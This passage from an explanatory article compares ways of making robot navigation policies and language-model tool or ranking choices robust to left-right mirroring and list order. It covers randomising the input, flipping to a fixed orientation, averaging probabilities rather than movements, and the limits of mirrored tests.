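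Randomizing the input is much cheaper, and it does less than it seems to. Suppose that at the start of each task the program tosses a coin and, on heads, flips the camera's pictures, reverses the steering commands and swaps "left" and "right" in the instruction. If flipping works perfectly, the robot's network is then equally likely to meet the version it handles well (86%) and the one it handles badly (78%). Its success rate becomes

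½ × 86% + ½ × 78% = 82%

in both kinds of corridor. The gap has disappeared, but the network is no better at anything, and in corridors with the door on the right the robot has become worse. Shuffling a list of tools has the same effect. It is fair to the suppliers over many requests, but a user whose agent picks the first tool regardless still gets an arbitrary choice.

Using a fixed orientation can work better. If the program flips the input only when the door is on the left, the network always receives an input with the door on the right, and the success rate should be about 86% in both kinds of corridor. One legged robot used the same principle, mirroring its state whenever it tilted towards its weaker side. However, the program must identify which side the door is on, and an error could send the robot the wrong way. Sorting a list of tools alphabetically makes the answer repeatable,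 but the tools at the top always keep their advantage.

### Averaging probabilities and averaging movements

Averaging uses both versions of the input for every decision. If the model gives a probability for each action, the averaged policy is

π̄(a | s) = ½ [π(a | s) + π(ga | gs)]

where g is the reflection. Mirroring the state and the action makes the two terms trade places, which leaves the sum unchanged. The averaged policy is therefore equivariant even if the network isn't. It also gives no probability to an action that the network rules out in both versions.

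Averaging the movements themselves loses this second property. Suppose a post stands directly in front of the robot. The network steers 20° to the left whether it is shown the original picture or the flipped one. The program mirrors the second movement back, which makes it 20° to the right. Either movement would avoid the post, but their average is 0°, so the robot drives into it. If the program averages the probabilities instead, left and right get 0.5 each, and it can pick one at random. It must then keep that choice until the robot is past the post. If it picked again ten times a second, the lefts and rights would roughly cancel and the robot would still hit the post.

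For a list, the program should average the probabilities for each item, not for each position. If a model gives tool B a probability of 0.8 when B comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the average is 0.6, whichever order the program receives. Lukassen and colleagues averaged the two orders for their eight decision models, which doubled the number of model runs. Averaging removes position bias by construction, but it doesn't help a model that can't tell which response is better. Accuracy changed by only −0.2 to +3.8 points, and only one model's gain was clearly more than chance.

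Outputs are harder to average when a model returns a whole ranking. In *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Bito, Ren and He (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B rank ten films for a user, then reversed the list and asked again. On a scale from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings), agreement was 0.67 with an ordinary prompt and 0.66 with a method that pools rankings from several shuffled lists. Pooled rankings from different shuffles agreed better with each other than single rankings did (0.79 against 0.71), so the reversal test may have compared rankings before pooling. Asking for one film at a time and removing it from the list raised agreement under reversal to 0.75 with ten films, and from 0.47 to 0.69 with 30. This method takes one request per film. It improved film recommendations but worsened book recommendations in a similar test, so consistency and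 quality need separate checks.

### After the robot passes

After a repair, the company should repeat the test on new corridors, including ordinary ones, in case the repair has damaged the original skill. It still has to check the success rate, even if the robot now does equally well on both sides and its flip rate is no higher than the noise floor, because tasks that fail in both versions, as 20 did here, count as consistent.

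A robot that has learned to look for blue doors would still pass a mirrored test. A robot that copes with mirrored corridors and with dim light may also fail in a dim mirrored corridor, but ten features with two settings each have 1,024 combinations, more than most companies will run. Tests can also miss rare failures, because even if the robot completed all 200 mirrored tasks, that result would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%.

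A pass on a mirrored test applies only where left and right are interchangeable. In a hospital where trolleys have to keep right, a robot that treats both sides alike may drive on the wrong side, so the company needs to test separately whether the robot follows that rule.
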